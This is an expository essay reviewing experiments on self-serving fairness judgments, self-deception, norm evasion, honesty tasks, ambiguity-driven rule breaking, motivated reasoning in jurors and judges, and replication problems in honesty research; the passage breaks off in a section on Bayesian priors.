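People can agree on who will get what and still disagree about whether it is fair. Suppose one person works seven hours at a task and earns $25, while another works ten hours. If they should earn the same in total, the second person should also get $25. If they should earn the same per hour, she should get $35.71. Both standards are defensible, but she has an obvious reason to prefer equal hourly pay.

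David Messick and Keith Sentis put this case to participants in 1979. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that participants cast as the ten-hour worker thought they deserved $35.24 on average, which is close to equal hourly pay. Those cast as the seven-hour worker thought the other person deserved $30.29, about halfway between the two standards. Since nobody was in doubt about the hours or the dollars, the convenient belief was, in Spiekermann's terms, about norm-facts rather than action-facts.

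*Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion* (Bicchieri and Chavez, 2013) describes a 1996 experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser in which the choice of standard mattered more. Pairs played an ultimatum game with 100 chips, each worth 30 cents to the proposer and 10 cents to the responder. An equal split of the chips gives the proposer $15 and the responder $5. The responder needs 75 chips for both players to get the same amount of money, $7.50 each. When both players knew what the chips were worth, proposers offered slightly more than half of the chips, and responders rejected about half of the offers.

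Each side seems to have applied the standard that paid it more. But the proposers may have thought an offer of equal chips was unfair and expected responders to accept it anyway. To tell which explanation was right, researchers needed to find out what people thought was fair, as well as what they did.

### One case file, two views of a fair settlement

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer based the experiment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) on a real lawsuit from Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One participant in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony.

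Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe the procedure. Before negotiating, participants wrote down what they thought a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement. They also guessed how much the judge had awarded, and earned a $1 bonus if they came within $5,000. The driver then received $10, with each dollar standing for $10,000 in the case, and the pair had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without an agreement cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they did not agree in time, the driver paid the judge's award of $30,560, and each side owed $25,000 in fees.

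Failing to settle was therefore expensive. If a pair agreed on $30,000 at once, the motorcyclist would end up with $3 and the driver with $7, compared with $0.56 and $4.44 if they never agreed.

In earlier experiments with this case, motorcyclists predicted awards almost twice as large as drivers did, and pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle. That link could have arisen because stubborn people both make extreme predictions and bargain badly. So in 1995 the researchers varied when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the file, and others only after reading the file and writing down their answers, just before negotiating.

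Of the pairs who learned their sides before reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. Konow (2000) adds in *Fair Shares* that the second group settled faster and were more likely to agree about the fair settlement and the judge's award.

By the time they negotiated, everybody had the same file, the same payoffs and a side to argue for, so a simple wish to win cannot explain the difference. The groups differed in whether they had a stake while reading. Autor suggests that it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate you have already made. He also notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter after accounting for how far apart the two sides' views were, as we should expect if timing affected settlement by changing those views.

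More information may not make people's judgments of fairness less biased. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) report a bargaining experiment in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Pairs with more biased views of fairness had longer strikes, and extra background information made the bias worse. More information gives each side more facts to choose from. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

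If people make self-serving judgments by ignoring unfavorable evidence, making them consider that evidence should reduce the bias. In the 1997 follow-up, Babcock and colleagues gave the lawsuit to 49 pairs of business students, who all knew their sides before reading it. In 23 pairs, the students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award. One of these pairs (4%) failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26 (35%). The average gap between the two sides' predictions was about $4,700 in the pairs that listed weaknesses and about $21,800 in the others.

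The instructions may have contributed to this result, because they also told participants that judges' rulings are often worse than people expect. A motorcyclist could have lowered her guess because of that hint, without thinking about the evidence. But Babcock and colleagues report that just telling people about the bias had made no difference in their earlier work. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

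The 1997 results also concern predictions of what a judge would do, which, unlike views of what is fair, can be checked against an outcome. When other researchers gave a similar prompt to students playing the two sides' lawyers, it reduced the bias in their predictions, but the bias in their views of a fair settlement persisted.

### Deciding again for strangers

Konow looked for the same kind of distortion in a dictator game. Pairs of students first prepared letters for mailing, and their earnings went into a joint account. In the most relevant version, everyone finished ten letters, but the dictator earned 55 to 75 cents per letter and the recipient earned 45 to 25 cents, for a total of $10 per pair. The instructions said that the difference was completely arbitrary.

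Konow's view is that most people accept an accountability principle, on which a person's fair share depends on what she can control and not on what she can't:

fair share = (own letters ÷ pair's letters) × pair's earnings

Since both students prepared ten letters, each should get $5. But a dictator whose letters earned 75 cents each could tell herself that she had brought in $7.50 and deserved to keep it.

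People with nothing at stake mostly agreed with the principle. When Konow paid a separate group a fixed fee to divide the money between two strangers, 87.5% split it equally. The dictators, who divided the money between themselves and another person, kept 59.2% on average.

Konow's model of what the dictators were doing can be written as follows:

U = v(y) − φ(y − f) − ψ(f − η)

Here y is the amount the dictator keeps, f is the amount she believes it is fair to keep, and η is what she would consider fair if she had no stake. She feels uncomfortable if she keeps more than she believes is fair (φ), and it takes some effort to believe something other than her honest view (ψ). She chooses f as well as y, though not necessarily consciously.

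Suppose that η, the amount that is actually fair for her to keep, is $5, and that each dollar she keeps is worth one unit. She loses half the square of the gap in dollars between what she keeps and what she believes is fair (f), and half the square of the gap between f and η. She does best by keeping $7 and believing that $6 is fair, which gives her 7 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 6. If she could not deceive herself, f would stay at $5, and she would keep $6 and get 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so self-deception makes her feel better and also take more.

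To measure f, Konow gave the dictators a second, unannounced decision. They received a fixed $3 to divide the earnings of two other strangers, one with the same rate per letter as the dictator and the other with the same rate as the dictator's recipient. Dictators who had knowingly kept an unfair share should now have split the money equally, because they had nothing to gain. Instead, dictators on average gave 55.8% to the stranger in their own position. The separate group, who had never had a stake, had given the equivalent stranger 50.8%.

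The choices of 31 of the 36 dictators fitted the model, and Konow sorted these into four types.

| First decision | Second decision | Konow's label | Share of the 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally | Split equally | Fair | 45% |
| Kept more than half | Split equally | Selfish | 16% |
| Kept more than half | Gave the stranger in their position the same share | Self-deceptive | 29% |
| Kept more than half | Gave that stranger more than half, but less than they had kept | Complex | 10% |

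On this reading, 12 of the 17 dictators who kept more than their fair share had deceived themselves at least partly. Konow estimates that self-deception explained 57% of the unfairness. That figure is an average of individual percentages, so it gives someone who kept slightly more than half the same weight as someone who kept everything. On average, unfair dictators kept 73.2% for themselves and gave 59.1% to the stranger in their position, so by group averages about 39% of the excess over half carried over to the second decision.

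### Did the dictators believe it?

A referee pointed out that the experimenter knew who had made each decision, so dictators may have repeated their first division to look consistent. Konow replies only that his data do not settle this, since about half of the unfair dictators repeated their division and the others gave less to the stranger. Someone who wanted to look consistent would probably not have cut the stranger's share, so this motive could apply to the self-deceptive type but fits the complex type less well.

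Alternatively, the dictators may have felt some loyalty to a person in their own position. They could have known that an equal split was fair and still favoured the stranger who resembled them, as people tend to do with members of their own group. The second decision removed their financial stake but not the resemblance, so it is not a perfect no-stake control.

Two details suggest that at least some of them had talked themselves into it. First, dictators with higher rates per letter gave more to the stranger in their position, with a difference of about 9 percentage points between rates of 75 and 55 cents. This makes sense if they were using the rate as a justification, since a bigger difference in rates is a better argument. However, higher rates did not lead dictators to keep more for themselves, as the model also predicts. Second, one dictator wrote on the questionnaire, "For some reason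 I believed that I was getting more money for a reason," despite having read the opposite in the instructions.

A further condition could separate loyalty from self-justification. Some students would prepare letters at the higher rate and then, without first dividing their own earnings, divide the money of two strangers, as the dictators did. If they also favoured the stranger with the higher rate, loyalty to someone like themselves would be enough to explain Konow's result. If they split the money equally, the dictators' bias would seem to come from having taken extra money and needing to justify it.

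### Sincere distortion and knowing evasion

Bicchieri and Chavez asked people directly what they considered fair. They distinguish norm manipulation, in which a person sincerely adopts the interpretation of a norm that suits her, from norm evasion, in which she privately breaks a norm she knows applies. A proposer manipulates the norm if she offers an equal number of chips and believes that is fair. She evades it if she thinks the offer is unfair but makes it because the responder doesn't know what the chips are worth.

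In one experiment, 32 proposers played ultimatum games over $10. They could offer an equal split, offer $2 and keep $8, or flip a coin to choose between those two offers. With the coin flip, the proposer never gets less than the responder. If the responder accepts whichever offer the coin selects, the proposer gets $6.50 on average and the responder gets $3.50.

Before each game, everyone filled in a questionnaire about which options were fair. In the first game, where responders would learn whether the proposer had used the coin, 81% of proposers and 52% of responders called the coin fair. Proposers guessed that 76% of responders would call it fair, while responders guessed 46%. Proposers were therefore more likely to hold the view that was convenient for them, and they overestimated how many responders shared it.

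This looks like sincere distortion, and Bicchieri and Chavez interpret it that way. They point out that 11 of the 14 proposers who chose the coin in the first game believed it was fair. But that share, 79%, is about the same as among all proposers, so those who used the coin were no more convinced of its fairness than those who didn't. The convenient belief seems to have come from being a proposer, whether or not the person acted on it. This fits the lawsuit experiment, where people's views diverged before they had made any offers.

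Each proposer also played two other versions of the game, in which the researchers changed what the responder knew.

| What the responder knew | Equal split | $8 and $2 | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the proposer had used the coin | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Nothing about the coin | 18 | 11 | 3 |
| That the coin was available, but not whether the proposer had used it | 14 | 15 | 3 |

In the last version, a proposer could choose to keep $8 and let the responder think the coin might have decided it. Fifteen did so, and 11 of them said the split was unfair. On average, they expected only 21% of responders to call it fair. These proposers don't seem to have deceived themselves about the norm. They limited what the responder could know about their action, much like the dictators who hid behind a small cake.

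Bargaining calculations may explain part of the change. The share of proposers who expected most responders to accept $2 when the proposer had chosen that offer directly rose from 48% in the first game to 71% in the last. Some proposers may have wanted the $8 from the start but waited until responders seemed less likely to reject the offer. All proposers also played the three versions in the same order, because other orders had confused people in pilot studies. Some may therefore have become more selfish with repetition.

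Manipulating a norm and evading it call for different remedies. Someone who evades a norm should behave better when others can see what she did, because she already agrees with them about what is fair. Being seen should have less effect on someone who has manipulated the norm to suit herself, because she thinks she has nothing to hide. She may do better if she judges the case before learning which side she is on, or if a neutral person judges it instead.

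### Advisers and the order of information

The lawsuit experiment changed people's judgments by changing when they learned about their stake. Researchers can use the same method to study professional advice, where the adviser may earn more from the product that is worse for the client.

In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a commission if they recommended a particular one. Some advisers learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others learned about it afterward, but before making their recommendation. Those who knew about the commission from the start gave more biased advice.

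At the moment of choice, both groups had the same information and could earn the same commission. An adviser who cared only about money, or who always weighed the commission against the client's interests in the same way, would give the same advice in either order. The difference suggests that the commission affects how advisers judge the investments before they have made up their minds. An adviser who has already concluded that one investment is better has to recommend against her own judgment to earn the commission on the other. In Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the work, Saccardo suggests delaying information about commissions and making the judgment less ambiguous.

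People often give too much weight to whatever they learn first, which could explain why the order mattered even if advisers had no wish to deceive themselves about the commission. A no-stake control would help here too. For example, advisers could learn, early or late, that somebody else would earn a commission on one of the investments. If the order mattered just as much then, the effect would have little to do with the advisers' own gain.

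In later experiments with more than 9,000 participants, two members of the team let advisers choose whether to see the commission or the information about quality first. All advisers would see both before making a recommendation. About 30% preferred to see quality first, which made it harder to distort their judgment, and over 40% preferred to see the commission first, some of them even at a cost. The researchers also assigned the order at random, and found that it curbed or encouraged self-serving advice only when advisers got the order they wanted.

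People who wanted to see the commission first may just have been curious about their pay. Those who wanted to see it last are more informative, because their preference is hard to explain unless they expected the commission to influence them. They seem to have anticipated their own bias, which participants in the lawsuit experiments apparently could not do even when told about it. Perhaps people find it easier to admit that money might tempt them than that their view of a dispute is one-sided.

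### Elastic justification

Order matters less if the facts are unambiguous. In the mid-1990s, the psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed that a factor people could not openly defend, such as a commission, influences their decision more when the legitimate considerations are less precise. He called this elastic justification.

Suppose an adviser is comparing two funds. The first has an expected return of 6%, and the second pays her a commission. If the second fund's expected return is known to be 5%, she can recommend it only by ignoring the numbers. But if analysts put its return somewhere between 3% and 8%, she can settle on 7% and recommend it with a clear conscience. Haisley and Weber's dictators did something similar when they took a favourable view of unknown odds.

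Bicchieri and Chavez's results for the two uneven options also fit Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning. Keeping $8 and offering $2 is hard to defend, and proposers were no more willing than responders to call it fair. In the first game, 9% of proposers and 22% of responders did so, but the difference was not statistically significant. The coin is easier to defend because both players face the same odds, and proposers were much more lenient than responders about it. If having a stake simply made people approve of whatever paid them more, proposers should have been more lenient about both options, especially the one that paid $8. This isn't a clean test of elasticity, because the coin is also more generous than the $2 offer.

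### Belief or public excuse?

Someone who argues for a convenient standard may not believe in it, and may have picked it as the argument most likely to persuade others. This possibility is a serious problem for evidence from outside the laboratory. Babcock and Loewenstein also studied negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Konow explains that each side chose comparison districts that favoured its own position, and that strikes were more common where the salaries in the two sides' lists were further apart. Autor points out that these lists could be strategic. A union negotiator, for example, may know that she has left out the low-paying districts.

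Posturing explains the lawsuit results less well. Participants earned a bonus for guessing the judge's award accurately, so a motorcyclist who exaggerated her guess to the experimenters would probably have lost money. The bonus was only a dollar, but she had little to gain from exaggerating. Failing to settle also cost participants money, which counts against pure posturing, though some pairs could have failed because both sides bluffed for too long. The evidence that participants were sincere is weaker for their views of a fair settlement, because they earned nothing for answering that question honestly.

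The same goes for the proposers who called the coin fair. Of the 14 who chose it when responders could see that they had, none chose it in the last game, when responders could not tell. Ten of them kept $8 instead. They may still have believed the coin was fair and just preferred the $8. But many of them seem to have chosen the coin partly because the responder could see them use it.

On average, proposers guessed that 76% of responders considered the coin fair, but the true figure was 52%. Researchers could pay proposers for accurate guesses, which would give a proposer who was only trying to appear fair a reason to lower her guess. A proposer who had convinced herself that most people agreed with her would not know that her guess was too high.

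## Self-serving readings of rules

People bend even simple written rules, such as "report the first number you roll". Such rules should leave less room for argument than questions of fairness, where each side can appeal to a respectable principle. How far people bend a rule seems to depend on what they can say in their own defence.

Psychologists study this with honesty tasks, in which participants report something and earn more for some reports than for others. In many of these tasks nobody else can check the report, so only the rule keeps a participant from claiming the larger payment.

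### Rolling the die again

In *Justified ethicality*, Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011) had participants roll a die under a cup and look at it through a hole. Participants earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some rolled once. Others rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted.

The experimenters could not tell who had lied, but they knew what honest reports should look like on average. Participants who rolled once gave reports close to that pattern. Participants who rolled three times gave reports that looked more like the highest of three rolls.

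| Number reported | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected if people report the first roll** | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 3.5 |
| **Expected if people report the highest of three** | 0.5% | 3% | 9% | 17% | 28% | 42% | 5.0 |

Someone with no qualms about lying would report a six every time. If 31% of participants had done that and the rest had told the truth, sixes would also have made up 42% of the reports, but fives only 12%. A pattern like the bottom row suggests instead that many people reported a number they had seen on a roll that didn't count.

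Forgetting which roll came first doesn't explain this, because random mix-ups would leave the average at 3.5. But participants could have misunderstood the rule and thought they should report their best roll. A no-stake control, with the same payment for every number, would show how many people read the rule that way when it earned them nothing extra.

People who have nothing to gain also seem to partly accept the excuse. In another experiment by Shalvi and colleagues, participants judged a lie less unethical when the reported number had come up on one of the later rolls. The liars may therefore not have had to deceive themselves much.

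Bassarak, Leib and colleagues (2017), in *What Provides Justification for Cheating*, tested whether people have to roll a better number themselves to use it as a justification for lying. They repeated the three-roll task with 181 German students, who earned €1 for each point they reported. In two of the three conditions, another participant made the second and third rolls and the student only looked at the results. Students lied to about the same extent in all three conditions, so seeing a better number may be enough to justify the lie.

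The study had only a 66% chance of detecting a small to medium difference between the conditions, so it could have missed a modest one. Without a single-roll condition, it also couldn't confirm that extra rolls increase lying.

### Misreading which number counts

A participant who reports her third die roll instead of her first presumably knows she is doing so, but in a 2015 experiment by Pittarello, Leib, Gordon-Hecker and Shalvi, participants could make a more innocent-looking mistake. They saw six dice on a screen and had to report the number on the one nearest to a target. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Ambiguous Situations Make It Easier to Justify Ethical Transgressions*, they gave the correct number in about 84% of trials when pay depended on the number reported, compared with about 90% when it depended on accuracy. When participants were paid by the number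 reported, their mistakes favoured the second-nearest die if it showed a higher number.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied how close the target was to the midpoint between two dice. Participants whose pay depended on the number they reported gave the tempting number more often when the target was near the midpoint, but participants paid for accuracy did not. This is the pattern expected of motivated errors, since ambiguity increased these mistakes only when participants could earn more by making them.

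*Visual saliency influences ethical blind spots and (dis)honesty* (Pittarello, Frătescu and Mathôt, 2019) tested the same idea with 60 participants and the digits 1 to 8, and found a much larger effect. A jittery line pointed roughly towards a target digit but leaned towards a neighbouring one. The table shows how often participants reported the target.

| | Pay depends on the number reported | Pay depends on accuracy |
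|---|---|---|
| **The neighbour is higher** | 34% | 72% |
| **The neighbour is lower** | 60% | 73% |

Poor eyesight or a confusing display would have produced errors in both columns, and carelessness would not have favoured high numbers. A few participants reported "8" almost every time, but removing them barely changed the results.

On some trials, the line pointed exactly halfway between two digits. Choosing the higher one is hardly a lie, because the display gives no reason to prefer the other. The figures in the table combine these trials with trials where the line pointed closer to the target, so they mix the convenient use of real ambiguity with plain misreporting. The main analysis also did not test whether convenient mistakes in particular increased with ambiguity, the more interesting result of the 2015 study.

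Pittarello and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and found that people looked early at the digit they would later report. The researchers infer that temptation quickly draws attention away from the honest answer, but someone who has decided to cheat will also look for a high number. In a second experiment, with 30 new participants, people reported the target more often when it had a stronger contrast than its neighbour. This result is more informative because a deliberate cheat has no reason to care about contrast, so at least some of the misreporting probably came from where people happened to look.

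In both studies, the comparison group earned money for being right, which gave people more reason to try hard than a control group with no stake would have. A third group paid a flat fee would show how much of the gap in accuracy comes from extra effort rather than from temptation.

### How far people stretch vague information

*Stretching the Truth* (Schweitzer and Hsee, 2002) reports four experiments on private information, including one about the mileage of a used car. People stretched the information further when it was vaguer, even when their incentives to misrepresent it stayed the same. If people cheated whenever they stood to gain, the vagueness would not have mattered. Suppose a seller with a broken odometer knows that her car has done between 74,000 and 76,000 miles. She can tell a buyer "74,000" without quite lying. If she knows only that the figure is between 60,000 and 90,000,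 she can say "60,000" with the same excuse. This is Hsee's idea of elastic justification applied to what people tell others.

If vagueness gives people an excuse to cheat, those who are better at resolving it should cheat less. Puntiroli, Kandul and colleagues tested this in *Seeing Through the Fog* (2025) with pictures of a five-bead necklace. Participants silently guessed which bead the computer would pick. They then had to find the chosen bead, marked by a striped pattern, and report how many steps clockwise it was from their guess. They earned more for reporting smaller distances, and only they knew what they had guessed.

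Honest reports should average 2.0 steps. Participants reported an average of 1.66 steps when the chosen bead was obvious and 1.02 when similar patterns on the other beads made it hard to find. Honest confusion cannot explain the drop, because a person who mistakes another bead for the chosen one is as likely to pick one far from her guess as near it. The reports could fall this way only if participants favoured beads close to their guesses, changed their memory of the guesses, or lied about the distance.

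In the difficult version, participants who found the right bead reported more honestly than those who did not. This may be because honest people try harder, although the researchers adjusted for the time each person spent. So in later studies they trained some participants to recognise the pattern and gave others practice that didn't help. The trained participants cheated less, even though nobody had mentioned honesty and lying still paid just as much. People who can easily find the bead have a harder time telling themselves they weren't sure.

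### A yellow light

Those tasks make the facts unclear, but not the rule. *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) studies a rule that costs people money to follow. American participants moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light and over a finish line. They began with 20 points, worth £1.00, and lost one point every second until they finished. The instructions said that the rule was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds, and that nobody would punish them for breaking it.

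When the light went straight from red to green, 58% of participants waited for green. In another version, the light turned yellow after nine seconds and green after 12. The rule and the payments were the same, but only 39% waited. The drop came entirely from people who moved between nine and 12 seconds, while the light was yellow. Very few people moved during those seconds in the first version, when the light was still red.

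Waiting from yellow to green cost three points, or 15p. People who moved on yellow had already given up more than twice that by waiting through the red light. Someone who cared only about money would have gone at once, and someone who cared only about the rule would have waited for green. Moving on yellow appealed to people in between, much as leaving the payoffs unread appeals to the moderates in Grossman and van der Weele's model.

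The stated rule was clear, since yellow isn't green. The excuse came from what people associate with a yellow light. Some participants may have been honestly unsure, because American traffic lights don't turn yellow between red and green. But they had seen an animation of the whole sequence and answered questions about the task correctly before starting. A version in which waiting cost nothing would show how many people still go on yellow.

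A separate group read about the task and rated how socially appropriate each choice was, earning a bonus if their rating matched someone else's. They disapproved less of moving after nine seconds when the light was yellow. These raters had no points to save, so part of the fall in compliance may reflect a sincere and widely shared view that going on yellow isn't so bad. But the bonus rewarded them for guessing what others thought, so their own views may have been stricter.

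Some participants first saw the recorded choice of an earlier player. The table shows the share who waited for green without a yellow light.

| What the earlier player did | Waited for green |
|---|---|
| No earlier player | 58% |
| Went at once, on red | 47% |
| Went after nine seconds, still on red | 39% |
| Waited for green | 64% |

Seeing another player break the rule reduced compliance, while seeing one follow it had little effect. Combining a yellow light with a player who moved on yellow reduced compliance no more than either did alone. Molleman and colleagues suggest that many people follow a costly rule until they have an excuse, and that one excuse is enough. Others don't use excuses, and 31% waited for green even in the condition with the lowest compliance.

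### Precise rules and vague standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. If people exploit vagueness, they should comply less with standards than with rules. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, found that rules and standards affected compliance differently only when people also had information about social norms.

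This seems to conflict with the traffic-light result, where ambiguity reduced compliance even when participants saw nobody else's behaviour. One possible reason is that a vague standard can make some people more cautious and others less. Under a $40 meal limit, a cautious employee and a bold one may each spend $40. If they are told only to be "reasonable", the cautious one may spend $25 for fear of criticism and the bold one $55. Their average spending is still $40, so an experiment that compares only average compliance would miss that the bold one has read the policy in her own favour. A yellow light leaves less room for the cautious response, because nobody can do more than wait for green.

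People also learn what a standard requires by watching others. If an employee's colleagues all claim for wine, "reasonable" seems to include wine, but the $40 limit doesn't change. That could explain why information about social norms affects standards and rules differently, though learning from others could also cause disagreement unrelated to self-interest.

### When the stake is loyalty

Most of these experiments involve small sums of money. Dan Kahan and his colleagues study a different stake, loyalty to a group and its values. The verdict does not affect how much money their participants receive, but it can favour people they sympathise with or people they oppose.

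In Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues' *They Saw a Protest* (2012), participants watched a video of a political demonstration and acted as jurors in the protesters' lawsuit against the police for breaking it up. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked access to a building. Jurors had to decide whether the protesters had broken a law against intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening people entering or leaving the building, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog.

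All participants watched the same video. Half believed it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed the protesters opposed "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from the US military. The researchers had also measured participants' values, including how far they favoured traditional hierarchy over equality and how far they put community before the individual.

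Kahan and colleagues found that participants with opposing values disagreed sharply about what the protesters had done, including whether they had blocked and threatened people. Participants who shared values but believed they were watching different protests also disagreed sharply. General attitudes to the police or to free speech cannot explain the second result, because they would lead a person to the same verdict whatever the protest was about.

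The two groups disagreed about what happened, such as whether anyone blocked the door, as well as how to read loose words like "intimidating". Their disagreement does not show which side saw the video more accurately, since each version gave both groups a reason to lean one way. Testing a protest about something neither group cared about would help show this. The disagreement also does not prove that a motive shaped what people saw, because they may hold different prior beliefs about how each kind of protester behaves.

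### Judges and ambiguous statutes

If loyalty affects jurors, it might also affect the judges who decide what the law means. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested 253 sitting judges, 800 members of the public, and groups of lawyers and law students. Values divided the judges as much as the public on questions such as climate change, so the judges had loyalties to protect.

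Participants read short cases whose outcome depended on an ambiguous statute, and the researchers varied who stood to benefit. In one case, participants decided whether defendants had littered by leaving water containers in the desert, either for migrants crossing the border or for workers building a fence to keep migrants out. In another, a police officer had disclosed information to a family-counselling centre that either supported or opposed abortion rights.

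The public's readings depended partly on who benefited. In the disclosure case, the two groups with the most opposed values, egalitarian individualists and hierarchical communitarians, mostly agreed when the centre supported abortion rights, with 52% and 53% respectively finding a violation. Kahan and colleagues report that the groups diverged when the centre opposed abortion. The share of egalitarian individualists who found a violation rose to 60%, an increase of only eight percentage points, and the groups were less divided in this case than in the other.

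The judges' and lawyers' readings did not follow their values in this way, but law students were almost as divided as the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience help people to resist loyalty, but only when they are reasoning about law. This resembles the bead experiment, where people who had learned to resolve an ambiguity made less use of it. But people who are good at setting politics aside may also be more likely to become judges or to stay in the job, which could explain some of the difference.

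The absence of an effect among 253 judges is also weaker evidence than it seems, because dividing them by values and by version of the case leaves small groups, in which a shift of eight points would be hard to detect. The littering case, where the public divided more strongly, is the better test.

The results also don't mean that politics has no influence in real courts. *Motivated Reasoning in the Field* points out that researchers have written extensively about how judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents behave differently on the US circuit courts. Appeals often raise questions that have several good answers under ordinary legal methods, and judges may sincerely think their values should help them choose. The cases in the experiment were short, and the judges may have found them easier than everyone else did.

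### Loopholes

A person can also understand what a rule means and still act on a different reading of it. Suppose the employee's company bans alcohol with dinner. She drinks two glasses of wine at the hotel bar, goes in to dinner, and claims the wine as a separate expense. She knows what the company meant but has chosen a reading that the rule's wording allows.

Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and their colleagues call this exploiting a loophole, and treat it as an intentional misunderstanding. In their account, people look for loopholes when they don't want what the speaker wants but would face bad consequences for openly refusing. A loophole gives them some of what they want with milder consequences, because the speaker has to consider that the listener may have misunderstood, or at least concede that the listener did what the words said.

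Their studies of children suggest that this skill develops early. Parents reported that their children began using loopholes at around five or six. Children who heard stories about a child refusing a request, obeying it or finding a loophole expected the loophole to cause less trouble than refusing. A child whose mother tells her to stop eating biscuits from the tin may therefore eat them from the packet. To do this deliberately, she has to know both what her mother said and what her mother wanted.

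That knowledge separates using a loophole from self-deception. People who deceive themselves need a justification they can believe, while someone using a loophole needs one she can defend to others, even if she doesn't believe it. She is closer to Bicchieri and Chavez's norm evaders than to their norm manipulators, although evaders hide what they did, while she can act openly and hide only what she understood.

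| | What she thinks the speaker meant | How she reads the same words when she has no stake |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest misunderstanding** | The convenient meaning | The same way |
| **Self-deception** | The convenient meaning | Probably in the ordinary way |
| **Loophole** | The ordinary meaning | In the ordinary way |

A no-stake control separates an honest misunderstanding from the other two, but it does not separate those two from each other. To do that, researchers need to know what the person thinks the speaker meant, and a loophole user has good reason to lie about it. They could pay her for correctly guessing what the speaker will later say he meant. A correct guess would take away her excuse, so the payment would have to be worth more to her than the excuse, or the question would have to come from someone who could not use her answer against her. Researchers have also begun to look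 for loophole use in language models.

The die-roll results could fit either of the last two rows. A participant who reports her third roll may feel that it is nearly as valid as the first, or she may want a number she can defend to others. Since nobody can catch her, she has little need of an excuse to give others, which makes it more plausible that the excuse is for herself.

### How reliable is honesty research?

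Some well-known findings about honesty have failed to replicate. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020, the same five researchers and two colleagues published six further experiments in which signing first made no difference.

The following year, the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated data in one of the original studies, in which customers told a car insurer how far they had driven. The distances were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 miles, whereas real drivers would cluster around typical distances. The journal retracted the paper. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them.

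In 2023 the same blog reported signs of tampering in another study from that paper, one that Gino had been responsible for, and in three more of her papers. Journals retracted those three as well. A Harvard investigation found that Gino had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data.

Neither Ariely nor Gino was an author of the experiments on dice, digits, beads, traffic lights, protests or statutes described above, and those experiments do not use the retracted data. But some of them draw on the same ideas. Pittarello and colleagues rely partly on a 2008 theory by Mazar, On Amir and Ariely that people cheat only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. One of the best-known experiments supporting that theory found that people stopped cheating after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. In 2018, a joint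 replication by 25 laboratories found no such effect.

Bassarak and colleagues used a creativity questionnaire from a 2012 paper by Gino and Ariely and, like them, found that more creative people cheated more. Bassarak's team collected its own data, so the problems with other papers don't discredit the result, but it is only a correlation, based on at most 165 students.

The evidence for some other findings has weakened without any suggestion of misconduct. Shalvi and two colleagues reported in 2012 that people lie more about a die roll under time pressure, which suggested that cheating is people's first impulse. Two preregistered replications, published in 2020, did not find this effect. Pittarello and colleagues had cited the original result as a reason to expect that temptation acts quickly. The evidence is mixed on whether people cheat more to reduce losses than to increase gains. In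 *Loss framing increases self-serving mistakes (but does not alter attention)* (2019), participants were twice as likely to make convenient mistakes to reduce a loss as to increase a gain, but some other studies have found no more cheating for losses than for gains.

The broader finding that people lie less than they could is much better supported. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants, and found that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This shows that people hold back from lying, but not that excuses make them hold back less. The traffic-light and bead experiments are better evidence for that than the original die rolls. The researchers preregistered those experiments and tested hundreds of people, and Molleman and colleagues had not committed in advance to predicting that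 ambiguity would make people less obedient.

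## Telling a motive from a difference in prior beliefs

The jurors in Kahan and colleagues' protest experiment disagreed about whether anyone had blocked the door. Sympathy for one side is one possible reason, and a difference in prior beliefs is another. Someone who has often heard of abortion protesters blocking clinic entrances has grounds for believing the police when a video is unclear, even if she doesn't care who wins the case.

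The main objection to research on motivated reasoning is that people who start with different beliefs, or who trust different sources, should read the same evidence differently even if none of them wants a particular answer. The objection is weaker when the stake is money, because experimenters can randomly choose who has a stake, so the groups start with similar beliefs on average. It is stronger for political loyalties, because experimenters can't assign them at random and people with different loyalties usually have different prior beliefs.

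### How honest readers come to disagree

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

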